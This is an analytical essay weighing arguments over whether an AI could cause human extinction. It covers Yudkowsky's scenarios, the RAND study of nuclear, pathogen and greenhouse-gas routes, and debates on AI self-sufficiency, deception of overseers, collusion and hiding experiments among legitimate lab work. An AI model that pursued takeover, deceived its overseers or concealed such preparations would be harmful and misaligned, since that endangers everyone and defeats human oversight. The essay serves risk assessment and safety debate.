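Yudkowsky and Soares now say in the supplement that the guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical to the argument", and that the takeover in the book's story does not assume that the AI can build things atom by atom. Another defence of the view, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, describes the case as a judgement of probability from many lines of evidence rather than a neat deduction. That's a reasonable way to hold a belief. It means that one failed example doesn't refute the whole case, but also that each failure should make the believer a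 little less confident. It fits awkwardly with *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky wrote that the lower bounds on nanotechnology were "sufficient to carry the point". If those bounds are no longer sufficient, the argument needs other support.

### Whether anyone can test the claim

The claim that a superintelligence would find some way to destroy humanity is hard to test, because nobody can list every possible route, let alone rule them all out. Building one and observing it might settle the question, but Yudkowsky stresses that people would get only one critical try. During the 2023 argument, one participant reasonably asked what could count as evidence against the claim if physical difficulties didn't, and anyone who makes the claim should have an answer.

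*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, offers a partial answer to the objection that people trying to foresee a superintelligence's actions are like chess beginners trying to foresee a grandmaster's moves. It accepts that there is some truth in this, but argues that people can still learn something by studying weaker AIs. It proposes choosing one technology, making explicit assumptions about the AIs (how many there are, how fast they run, what machines they control) and estimating how long they would need to develop it. If a billion AIs, each at least as good as the top human experts, could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much smarter ones surely could too.

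This sort of calculation has worked before. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before any rocket reached space. Epoch AI admits that it chose its examples to make the point, and that the record might look far worse if all the failures were known.

The method is better at confirming Yudkowsky's claim than at refuting it. If a billion expert-level AIs could not build the technology, a superintelligence might still be able to, or might use a different one. But if analysts worked through the most promising candidates and kept meeting the same obstacle, such as the time needed for experiments, it would be much harder to believe that a superintelligence would get round it every time. Very few people have tried this so far. Epoch AI could think of only one public analysis of this kind, on solar power.

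### Defeat without new technology

A different version of the argument needs neither superintelligence nor exotic inventions. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, assumes that AIs have roughly human abilities and considers what would happen if they all turned against humanity. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so the post estimates that the computers used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That would equal 5 or 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, reserves included.

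Copies of an AI could earn money and rent more computers, and there might soon be billions of copies. Meanwhile, companies and governments would be giving AIs control of businesses, robots and weapons because it was profitable or useful. If people had already given the AIs ordinary weapons, they would not need to discover a secret one. People might try to switch the AIs off, but by then much of the economy would depend on them.

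The figure of several hundred million comes from one model of training costs and assumes such an AI arrives around 2036, so it could be badly wrong. The argument would hold even if it were, because it depends much more on the AIs acting together, which the post assumes. One objection is that AIs belonging to rival companies and countries would keep each other in check. Cold Takes replies that this won't help if AIs in general have different goals from humans and are willing to cooperate against them. Kraus thinks people might not need perfect control over AIs to prevent widespread collusion. If a large minority stayed loyal, humanity would have defenders with the same abilities as the attackers.

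Cold Takes uses "defeat" to mean that the AIs could kill, enslave or confine everybody, so a defeated humanity might still be alive. AIs that ran farms and power stations might go further and stop supplying people, but they would first need to manage without human workers. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, says that AIs seem to need this self-sufficiency to cause full extinction, which means running the mines, chip factories and power plants with no human help. She thinks AIs will more likely than not reach that point within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debates her there, puts the chance at under 10 per cent within twenty years, because robots that work well in a demonstration take a long time to become cheap and durable. Yet he thinks that enough smart AIs would probably "figure something out",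 even if it took decades.

The need for human workers would slow an attack but might not prevent it. *One does not simply replace the humans*, a reply to Yudkowsky's scenario, argues that an AI could not replace human industry before people noticed and fought back. One commenter agreed that a sudden takeover was unlikely for a while, but pointed out that humans could lose power first and die later.

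This version of the argument relies least on undiscovered science. It is also the furthest from a cheap and simple method, since it requires an industrial economy full of capable robots. But people would have built that economy, so the AIs would not have to.

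## The case that killing everyone is very hard

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, May 2025), Michael Vermeer and his colleagues Lathrop and Moon began from the opposite expectation to Yudkowsky's. They hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed, and then they tried to disprove it.

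The team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. They took three dangers that people commonly regard as existential (nuclear war, disease and climate change) and worked out how an AI might exploit each one. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that they counted only the end of the species, not a global catastrophe or the collapse of society.

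The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis rather hard to refute, because showing that a scenario might work is not enough. Even if all three scenarios had failed, that would have supported the hypothesis only modestly, since an AI might use a fourth. In fact, the team came close to refuting its hypothesis.

### Nuclear war

The nine nuclear-armed states have more than 12,000 warheads. Vermeer's team concluded that even if an AI launched every one, some people would most likely survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter (the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked out sunlight). There are about 680,000 people for every warhead, spread across the planet. Vermeer adds that the warheads couldn't contaminate all the world's usable farmland, and that even the worst choice of targets would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

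Scientists still disagree about nuclear winter, as the Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* explains, and in recent years the US National Academies convened a committee to assess the research. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* is much more pessimistic than RAND, predicting a famine that would kill most humans and large animals in a mass extinction similar to the one that killed the dinosaurs. The dispute matters more for estimates of the death toll than for the question of extinction, because a famine that killed most people could still leave a great many survivors.

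RAND's conclusion applies to the weapons that exist now. The Debrief reported that Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, told a panel that today's arsenals probably could not cause extinction, but that a country could plausibly build one that would "if it really wanted to". Such an arsenal would need more and bigger bombs, which puts it out of reach of a small group with little money.

The RAND study considered three ways in which AI might lead to a nuclear attack, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length. A government might give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI might deceive the people who make them, or it might gain unauthorised control of the weapons. The study did not find that AI makes nuclear war unlikely, and in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory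 points out that RAND treats the deception and the unauthorised control as serious risks. They fall short of extinction risks only because RAND thinks people would survive the nuclear winter.

### Disease and deliberate warming

The team took disease more seriously. Vermeer writes that pathogens with a combined lethality of nearly 100 per cent are probably possible, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle is that some communities would cut themselves off once they saw what was happening, and the AI would have to reach them or kill them in some other way. How well isolation would work depends on the mathematics of epidemics, which needs separate treatment. RAND could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

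The threat from climate change depends on its cause. If an AI accelerated ordinary warming, people could move to places that were still habitable, at the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit for humans.

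The Sociable quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". Of the three scenarios, it was the strongest challenge to the hypothesis, but it gets the least attention in arguments about AI. According to the report, it is unclear how an AI would be instrumental in it.

Using these gases would also be far from cheap or simple. The attacker would need a huge chemical industry and would have to hide the factories, their purpose and their effects from international monitors. Spreading the work over many years would allow smaller factories but give inspectors longer to find them. The atmosphere would carry the gases to every island, including those a disease might not reach, but a disease would not need an industry to produce it. RAND found no scenario that combined the reach of the gases with the low cost of a disease.

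On whether AI will one day kill everyone, Vermeer says it is "not absurd to say it could". *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review of the possible causes, likewise says that extinction may seem unlikely but that nobody can rule it out. Both statements would be true whether the chance was one in ten or one in a million.

### What an AI would need

From the three scenarios, the RAND team drew up a list of four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction.

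1. It would have to have extinction as its objective.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed.
4. It would have to carry on without people to maintain it.

Vermeer says that an AI would need all four to succeed. The fourth is probably the hardest to meet, because the early success of an attack makes it harder to finish. Suppose that a disease killed 99.99 per cent of people, chosen at random. A power station with 500 workers would have only about a 5 per cent chance of having any survivors. The grid would fail, and the AI would lose its data centres, factories and communications just when it had to look for the remaining people. They would be the hardest to find, because they would include the most remote and the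 best prepared, and they would know that something was trying to kill them. Vermeer expects that by then the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

Human attackers would have the same trouble, and they would also have to survive their own weapon. A cult that lost most of its members to the disease it released would be unable to search the Pacific islands for survivors.

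The requirement that the AI intend extinction is easier to dispute. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* argues that an AI could make the planet uninhabitable while pursuing something else, and that humans, though resilient, would not survive this. The AI might cover the Earth's surface with power plants and data centres and scorch it with their waste heat, or take the planet apart for raw materials.

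Remoteness would not save survivors from an AI that did these things. But an AI that can take planets apart would no longer need human help, so the example assumes that it has already met RAND's hardest condition. RAND's claim that extinction would not be a plausible accident also covers only the three scenarios it examined, all of which start from something like the present world.

### Whether an AI could do without people

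AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone too early might also destroy itself. It was responding to Yudkowsky's suggestion that everybody might fall dead in the same second. If that happened in anything like today's society, the group argues, the AI would lose too.

AIs run on electricity from a grid that people operate and repair. The specialised chips they use last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Only a few companies, in different parts of the world, can do the work at each stage. Much of the knowledge exists only in their engineers' minds, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

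AI Impacts accepts that a very clever AI might be able to learn all this, but says it would have to practise first or else stake its future on skills it had never tried. Practice would be hard to hide, because people should find it much easier to notice that an AI is making its own chips than to tell whether it is lying about its intentions. The AI could instead force or persuade skilled workers to carry on until it no longer needed them, but it would then need all the relevant people, across many countries, to cooperate.

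The argument works best against an AI that wants to survive. AI Impacts replies that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize the world's resources, though it admits that murder-suicide happens among humans. An AI that wanted everyone dead and didn't mind dying would have no reason to hold back. It would still struggle to kill everyone, because unless its first attack did so, it would lose its power supply while some people were still alive.

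A commenter on the post complained that it overstates the difficulties because it never considers how an AI would try to solve them. The objection has some merit. The dead would leave behind solar panels, spare parts and far more chips than a small number of AIs could use. An AI with a few capable robots might run on these for years while it learned to make more. The post's argument is therefore much weaker against an AI that has good robots than against one that has none.

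Forecasts differ on how long the dependence will last. Cotra argued in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) that it could plausibly end within five to ten years. Timothy B. Lee, who debated her, has a median estimate of 50 years and gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it will never end. He thinks that if everybody in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know particular things about particular machines.

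Cotra answers that companies will have trained AIs to do much of this work because it is profitable, and that AIs may become good enough at learning to start an unfamiliar job badly and improve by trial and error. She also thinks that software holds back today's humanoid robots more than their bodies do. Lee is more worried about the bodies, because a robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor cannot replace a worker who lasts for decades.

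Cotra's point about profit weakens the argument that people would notice. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* supposes that an AI would need robots that build more robots, until the robotic economy was comparable in size to the world economy, and admits that hiding this could be difficult. But an AI would not have to hide chip factories that it was running for its owners' profit, and people might see the whole preparation as economic growth. A RAND paper warns that, once robots are common, millions of them could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

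An AI that still partly depended on human labour might keep some people alive. Cotra and Lee discuss a world in which AIs direct human workers through cameras and earpieces. Cotra suggests that thousands of people might be enough if millions of robots did most of the work. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because someone has to be on site wherever a machine needs attention, such as at a mine in Chile. If Lee is right, such an AI would have a strong reason not to cause human extinction, though the people it kept alive would still be badly off.

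### Routes the study left out

The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would confine itself to nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. In its view, RAND's researchers tried to predict what something vastly cleverer than themselves would do.

Three routes can't represent every route, but most of the obstacles RAND found apply to other routes too. Any method, including a new invention, has to reach people who live far apart and have taken shelter, and any attacker who fails to kill everyone at once needs some way to continue the attack. Yudkowsky's airborne machines would overcome these obstacles if anybody could build them, so the objection is strongest if such technologies are possible.

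RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater have since responded to the idea that a superintelligence could do practically anything. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* argues that it would be "extraordinarily capable but still bounded", because it would have to work within the limits of computation, information theory and physics. This is true, but Yudkowsky's argument already allows for physical limits, and their existence doesn't show that killing everyone is beyond them.

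The RAND report also acknowledges that a capable attacker would probably combine methods. A disease would not have to be as lethal if a second attack killed many of the survivors. A much smaller population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, even if it was large enough to recover in normal circumstances.

A second method of attack adds little if it misses the same people as the first. If each method missed one person in 10,000 independently, about 82 people in the world would survive both. If both missed exactly the same people, 820,000 would survive. The real number would fall between these, probably well above 82, because distance and shelter protect people against many things at once. Combining methods also means controlling more systems without getting caught, so it makes extinction more achievable mainly for very powerful attackers.

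### Taking control first

Vermeer calls each of the scenarios "immensely challenging". His critics reply that the difficulty depends on what the attacker has already achieved. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The Existential Risk Observatory calculates that Germany gained control of the country by killing about 0.01 per cent of its people. An AI that took control of the world in the same way could then kill everyone without needing to hurry.

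This is the best of the published criticisms because it removes the difficulty of chasing survivors through a collapsing world. Civilisation would not have to collapse until the AI was ready. But the bombing worked because a large German army was already in the country, so it is a poor guide to how an attacker without an army would take control. The Dutch also survived the occupation as a people. An occupier usually wants the inhabitants to keep working, and so would an AI that still needed miners and engineers.

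RAND's list can accommodate much of this criticism. An AI that ruled the world would already control the physical systems and have no need to hide, but it would still have to intend to kill everyone and be able to operate without people. The critics have shown that an AI could meet RAND's conditions one at a time, over decades if necessary, which makes extinction more plausible than if it had to meet them all in one attack, but they have not shown that taking control would be easy.

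More facts about the present world would probably not settle the dispute. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse arguments about AI from Lex Fridman's interview podcast, and found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions on existential risk. The two sides seldom disagreed about current facts. They differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but RAND and its critics differ in the same way. They don't dispute the number of warheads, but they disagree about whether an AI could gain control of the world and then manage without humans.

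They also draw different lessons. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because he thinks people greatly value its benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases, improve pandemic monitoring and invest in AI safety research. The Existential Risk Observatory calls his approach "wait and see" and thinks it irresponsible. Vermeer's measures seem sensible whoever is right, but his case against a shutdown requires some idea of how likely the catastrophe is, which the study was not designed to provide.

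Much of the reassurance in RAND's work comes from the time people would have to notice an attack and respond, but that time is less useful without a plan. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer also co-wrote, describes a series of exercises about a robot insurgency. The participants wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, infrastructure that could better withstand an attack, and a detailed response plan prepared before the crisis.

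## How much can be worked out without experiments

How much warning people would get of an attack depends a good deal on how far reasoning can replace experiment. An attacker who could work out a complete plan just by thinking would give almost none, because they would not have years of laboratory work to hide.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky thinks people badly underestimate how much a superintelligence could infer from very little evidence. His 2008 short story *That Alien Message* is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars start to change brightness, one star per second, and over about seven weeks the changes encode about 4.2 million binary digits. After years of study, scientists conclude that the pattern is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Two more pictures arrive at ten-year intervals. By the time the third arrives, the scientists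 have a fairly good theory of how things move in the senders' universe, though hardly any time has passed for the senders.

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence watching our world would be in the position of those scientists. He writes that with a webcam, it "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still consider Newton's older theory more likely. General relativity is Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time.

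Yudkowsky's argument relies on an ideal method of reasoning called Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis that can be written as a computer program, gives more weight to shorter programs, and discards those that the data contradict. A program for general relativity could be quite short, and a few frames of video contain millions of bits, which might be more than enough for this method to pick it out. The method needs infinite computing power, however, and Yudkowsky says he would bet, though not at very extreme odds, that even a superintelligence would never come close to making efficient use of what it sees.

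The computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that the frames don't contain the necessary information, however many bits they hold, because most of the bits are redundant or irrelevant. A 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on contains little useful information, and once it is clear from a few frames that the apple accelerates steadily, the next thousand add very little.

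Newton's law says that all masses attract each other. A video of two apples falling side by side shows them accelerating downwards at the same rate with no visible attraction between them, which looks like evidence against the law. For apples of 0.1 kilograms half a metre apart, titotal calculates that the attraction would move them about the width of an atom in ten seconds. He made an arithmetical slip, and the true figure is roughly ten times larger, or just over a billionth of a metre, but that is still too small for any webcam to detect. A light breeze would push on each apple several billion times harder than the other apple pulls on it. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the eighteenth century, he needed a large lead ball, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

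Many other explanations would fit the video. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. To prefer Newton's explanation, the AI would have to assume there was an enormous mass outside the picture. Titotal also reveals that the apple and grass in his illustrations are computer graphics, made with software that includes neither theory of gravity.

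The spaceship example supports Yudkowsky a little. Einstein arrived at general relativity partly by noticing that gravity and acceleration feel the same from inside a closed room, so an inventive enough mind might well write down his theory as one possibility among many. But an AI couldn't safely build anything on that theory without a reason to trust it over the others, and for that it would need observations that the theories predict differently.

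An experiment with a small AI model shows how the same data can support different theories. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems that weren't in its training data. They then trained it further on a few examples of the gravitational forces involved and had it predict the rest. Its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

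Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that part of the trouble was how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. When Liu's team used continuous coordinates and added noise during training, a network learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it began to represent Newton's forces. Both the ellipses and the forces predict where a planet will go, but only the forces would help an engineer send a rocket there.

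Liu and colleagues regard their added assumptions as simple and general, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to automate science, but they already knew which law they were looking for. The networks in both studies were tiny by current standards, so the results provide little evidence about the limits of a superintelligence. They do show that a model can predict accurately within the range of its data and still go wrong outside it. A plan to do something unprecedented would depend on predictions outside that range.

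### Knowing the laws and using them

A real AI could read a physics textbook, so it would not have to learn physics from an apple. Titotal acknowledges that a real system would be far less constrained than the one in his example.

The humans in Yudkowsky's story also use experiments. They eventually get onto the aliens' internet, read a handful of physics papers and learn "far more from their experiments than they had". They then trick alien laboratories into making proteins. They also have half a billion years to think while three days pass for the aliens, so they think about 60 billion times faster. That is about six million times the minimum 10,000-fold advantage that Yudkowsky and Soares give a superintelligence.

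The more realistic case is an AI that has read all of published science and must work out what some new molecule, material or organism would do. The relevant physics is mostly known. Chemistry follows almost entirely from the Schrödinger equation, which describes how electrons and atomic nuclei behave. But nobody can solve it exactly for most things of practical interest.

Electrons affect one another, so a calculation has to keep track of every possible arrangement of all of them together. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. On a very coarse grid with ten points in each direction, each electron has 1,000 possible positions, so there are 1,000^28, or 10^84, possible arrangements, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Multiplying the computer's memory by a million would make room for two more electrons.

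Chemists have much better methods than this grid, but the exact ones still quickly become impractical as molecules get larger. The usual standard for accuracy is an approximation called CCSD(T), which calculates how electrons move in pairs and adds an estimate for groups of three. *Benchmarking Simulacra AI's Quantum Accurate Synthetic Data Generation for Chemical Sciences* (2025), a company's paper, notes the method's reputation as the "gold-standard" but says it deserves this only under certain conditions, such as when a molecule is close to its resting shape.

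The computation needed for CCSD(T), a quantum chemistry method, typically grows as the seventh power of the size of the system, according to *Derivative Informed Learning of Exchange-Correlation Functionals* (2026). Doubling the size therefore multiplies the work by 128. If a calculation takes an hour for one molecule, it would take about 1,100 years for a molecule ten times as large. A computer a million times faster could handle a molecule only about seven times as large in the same time.

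Density functional theory needs much less computation because it works with the overall density of electrons rather than with all their possible arrangements. Computing time grows at most as the cube of the system's size, according to *Gold-Standard Chemical Database 137 (GSCDB137)* (2025), so doubling the size multiplies the time by at most eight. The theory would be exact if one missing term were known. Chemists have proposed hundreds of approximations to that term, and they often choose between them by checking them against experiments.

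A superintelligence would presumably find better approximations, and nobody has shown that the present ones are near the limit. A large and reliable quantum computer might help too, since it would follow the same quantum rules that make these calculations hard for ordinary machines. But quantum computers speed up only certain kinds of problem, and an attacker who relied on one could not do these calculations in the ordinary data centres that make an escaped AI so hard to contain.

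### Why small errors matter

Approximate answers are good enough for many purposes, but chemical reactions are unusually sensitive to error. Before molecules can react, they have to get over an energy barrier. The rate is roughly

k = A × e^(−E/RT)

where E is related to the height of the barrier, T is the temperature, R is a constant, and A reflects things such as how often the molecules meet in the right way. Because the barrier is in the exponent, a small mistake in it becomes a large mistake in the rate. At room temperature, an error of about 1.4 kilocalories per mole changes the predicted rate tenfold. Breaking an ordinary bond between two carbon atoms takes about 85 kilocalories per mole, so this error is less than 2 per cent of the energy of a single bond.

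In *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) say that reliable prediction usually requires errors below about 1 kilocalorie per mole. Existing versions of density functional theory do not reach that accuracy across a wide range of chemistry. As a result, a large fraction of the candidate drugs and materials that researchers choose by computer fail in the laboratory.

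In a study of a bacterial enzyme, *The Activation Entropy Change in Enzymatic Reaction Catalyzed by Isochorismate-Pyruvate Lyase* (2017), the calculated energy barrier was 2.2 kilocalories per mole too low with the enzyme present and 2.5 too low without it. Errors of that size would make the reactions seem about 40 and 70 times faster than they are. But the errors nearly cancelled when the two reactions were compared. The enzyme speeds up the reaction about 2,800 times according to the calculation and about 4,400 times according to experiment. A method that is inaccurate for each of two similar molecules may therefore still work quite well for a designer who only needs to know which one is better.

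Even a perfectly calculated barrier would not guarantee an accurate rate, because molecules can cross the barrier and then come back, as Ruoff (2026) points out in *What Rate Theories Compute*. He also describes a well-studied enzyme for which changing the starting assumptions, but not the data, moved an estimated energy from 7.3 to 17.2 kilojoules per mole, a difference of about 2.4 kilocalories per mole. In another of his examples, recent calculations of how fast a dissolved molecule breaks down left out a potentially important form of the molecule, an omission that better arithmetic would not fix.

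An experiment avoids much of this difficulty because the real material includes every electron. It can also reveal facts that no theory could supply, such as the impurities in a particular lump of silicon. Unless someone has measured those, even a flawless calculation for pure silicon will not give the lump's properties.

How much these errors would hamper a plan depends on whether the planner can correct them along the way. An AI could begin with a rough model, watch what happened and adjust, as a driver does with the steering wheel. But it would then be running experiments, and if it made its adjustments after an attack had begun, the people it was attacking could observe the results too.

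### What proteins show

The best evidence that an AI can avoid an intractable calculation comes from proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that usually folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. For decades, researchers tried to predict these shapes by simulating the forces between the atoms. This worked for some small proteins, but most required far too much computing. AlphaFold 2 learned from examples instead, and it was right far more often.

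So a problem may be solvable even if the obvious way of solving it would take too long. In computer security, for example, a code may be unbreakable by any practical calculation, but an attacker can sometimes recover the key by timing how long a computer takes to use it.

But AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had determined experimentally over half a century. It also compares each protein with related ones from other species, so it benefits from the results of evolution. Both kinds of data are much scarcer for a protein unlike anything in nature, and they barely exist for most other kinds of chemistry. AlphaFold 2 shows that an AI can get much more out of old experiments than people had managed to, which is worrying in itself because the scientific literature contains a great many of them.

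Luise and colleagues offer evidence that an AI could sometimes learn from calculations instead of experiments. Their program, Skala, estimates the missing term in density functional theory. They trained it mostly on about 400,000 energy differences computed by slower, more accurate methods, and it improved as they added data. On a standard set of tests of main-group chemistry, which leaves out metals such as iron and copper, its weighted average error is 2.8 kilocalories per mole. That is better than the leading hybrid functionals, a widely used class of approximations that need more computation. An error of that size in an energy barrier would still change the calculated reaction rate about a hundredfold. An AI with enough computers could keep producing training data of this kind without a laboratory, but only for systems small enough for the accurate methods to handle.

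A designer also has an advantage over someone who has to predict whatever nature presents. Engineers can build a bridge whose behaviour they understand without knowing how every possible pile of steel would behave. Similarly, an AI designing proteins only needs to find some that behave predictably. Proofs that a class of problems is hard in general don't rule this out, since many individual problems in the class may be easy.

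Protein designers already work this way. They used to test thousands of designs to find a few that worked. In developers' tests reported in 2023, 19 per cent of the proteins designed with the program RFdiffusion attached to the intended target. In developers' tests of a later program, BindCraft, reported in Nature in 2025, between 10 and 100 per cent of designs worked, depending on the target, with an average of about 46 per cent.

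At a 46 per cent success rate, someone who makes five designs has about a 95 per cent chance that at least one will work, if their successes are independent. If a device needs ten such parts and nobody can test them first, the chance that all ten work is 0.46^10, or about 1 in 2,400. A designer who can test each part separately might need only a few attempts at each. Access to a laboratory therefore matters a great deal even to a very good designer, because a short series of experiments would make a nearly hopeless project fairly easy.

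Attaching to a target is also one of the simpler things a protein can do. The parts of a working protein machine would have to fit together, move in the right order and avoid interfering with one another, and the success rate for attachment is a poor guide to how often designs would do all three.

An attacker could build a weapon entirely from components it understood well, but it could not choose the atmosphere, human bodies and societies that the weapon would act on. To cause extinction, the weapon would have to work on people of every age and state of health, in every climate, including people with unusual resistance that no scientist had recorded. An attacker could correctly predict the effect on the average person and still misjudge enough other people for the species to survive.

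### Proofs and enzymes

In 2026, AI has progressed fastest where it can check its own answers. In July 2025, the best AI solved about 5 per cent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version, and Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared the tier saturated. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI said the results without such proofs could contain errors.

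Mathematicians don't have to wait for physical experiments, so an AI can discard a million bad proofs and keep trying, using only some electricity. These results are strong evidence that machines can do more than repeat what people already know. They are much weaker evidence that an AI could design a new organism or material without testing it, because no program can check such a design as reliably as Lean checks a proof.

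The record in laboratory science is harder to interpret. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that its AI, Claude, had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a research group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the same system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, the discovery owed a good deal to its earlier work. Claude's reasoning could still be impressive, but this would not be an example of an AI working out new biology by itself.

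This dispute shows why it is hard to measure how much an AI can do without a laboratory. Nearly everything an AI knows about nature comes from experiments people have run, and those people may have told it more than they realise. A fairer test would be to have an AI predict the results of many new experiments before anyone runs them, and to count its failures as well as its successes.

### Faster laboratories

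An AI that needs experiments might do them very quickly. In an automated laboratory, robots mix samples, take measurements and pass the results to a program that chooses what to try next. Such laboratories can work all night and run many tests at once. If an AI ran enough of these laboratories, its need for experiments might seem to matter very little.

How much time robots and a very fast AI would save depends on what the experimenter is waiting for. If a project needs 20 rounds of testing, each depending on the results of the one before, and people take two weeks per round, the project takes 40 weeks. If robots and AI cut each round to little more than the three days needed to grow cells, it would take about 60 days. Doubling the number of robots would not shorten this further, because the cells would still take three days to grow in each round.

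Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a tenth of a job can't be sped up, the whole job can never go more than ten times faster, however quickly the rest gets done. Some experiments involve hardly any unavoidable waiting. Many chemical reactions finish in seconds, and an AI could test thousands of materials in the time a person takes to test one. Other experiments take much longer, such as finding out whether a substance persists in the soil for years or how an illness develops over months.

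A clever experimenter can reduce the number of rounds by testing many possibilities at once and choosing the most informative tests. Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that a superintelligence would need far fewer experiments than people do. It might also simulate the slow parts, but it would have to compare some of its simulations with real results to find out how far it could trust them.

So automation would shorten the delay, perhaps from decades to months in some fields, but not remove it. That could be enough for an attacker, because people who expected to have ten years to notice a dangerous project might have only ten weeks.

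They might still notice it, because laboratories use materials, break down and leave records, and each failed test gives somebody a chance to ask what it was for. This protection is much weaker if an AI already runs thousands of laboratories for legitimate customers, since a few dozen odd experiments would be easy to overlook among millions of ordinary ones. Somebody would have to check what the machines were making. An AI could probably do this better than a person, as long as it wasn't working with the attacker.

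Even the fastest laboratory could test only the parts of a plan for extinction. To predict that nobody would survive, the attacker would have to work out how weather, trade, governments and frightened people would behave together, and would never have observed most of these in such conditions. A small rehearsal would leave out the people who are hardest to reach, and one large enough to include them would warn everyone.

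## Whether self-replicating nanomachines could be built

The self-copying machines in Yudkowsky's story are based on the ideas of the engineer Eric Drexler, who introduced them to the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out much of the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992). Drexler hoped they would bring abundance, because he thought machines that could put every atom in its place could make almost anything cheaply, including more machines.

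Chemists usually make a substance by mixing ingredients in a liquid or a gas, where the molecules collide at random. In mechanosynthesis, a tool would instead carry a few reactive atoms to an exact spot, bond them there and pull away. Drexler designed gears, bearings and arms to be made of diamond and similarly stiff materials, known as diamondoid. One arm would contain about four million atoms and put molecules in place a million times a second. Vast numbers of arms working side by side could make the parts of a factory, and that factory could make another.

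### Grey goo

The physicist Freeman Dyson, who lectured on self-reproducing machines in 1972, was perhaps one of the first scientists to worry about them, according to Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). Drexler gave the fear its best-known form in 1986, when he warned that artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the grey goo problem.

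Drexler later retreated from the grey goo scenario. In 2004, he and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturing doesn't require a free-living replicator, and Drexler said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". The factory planned by the Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose group of researchers that Freitas and Merkle started in 2000, is an example of the alternative. It would sit on a desk, need cooling and a supply of simple hydrocarbons such as propane, and run on electricity, so unplugging it would stop it.

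Drexler backed away from his warning about accidents, but somebody could still try to build a free-living replicator on purpose. It would be much harder to design than the factory because it would have to find and process its own fuel and raw materials.

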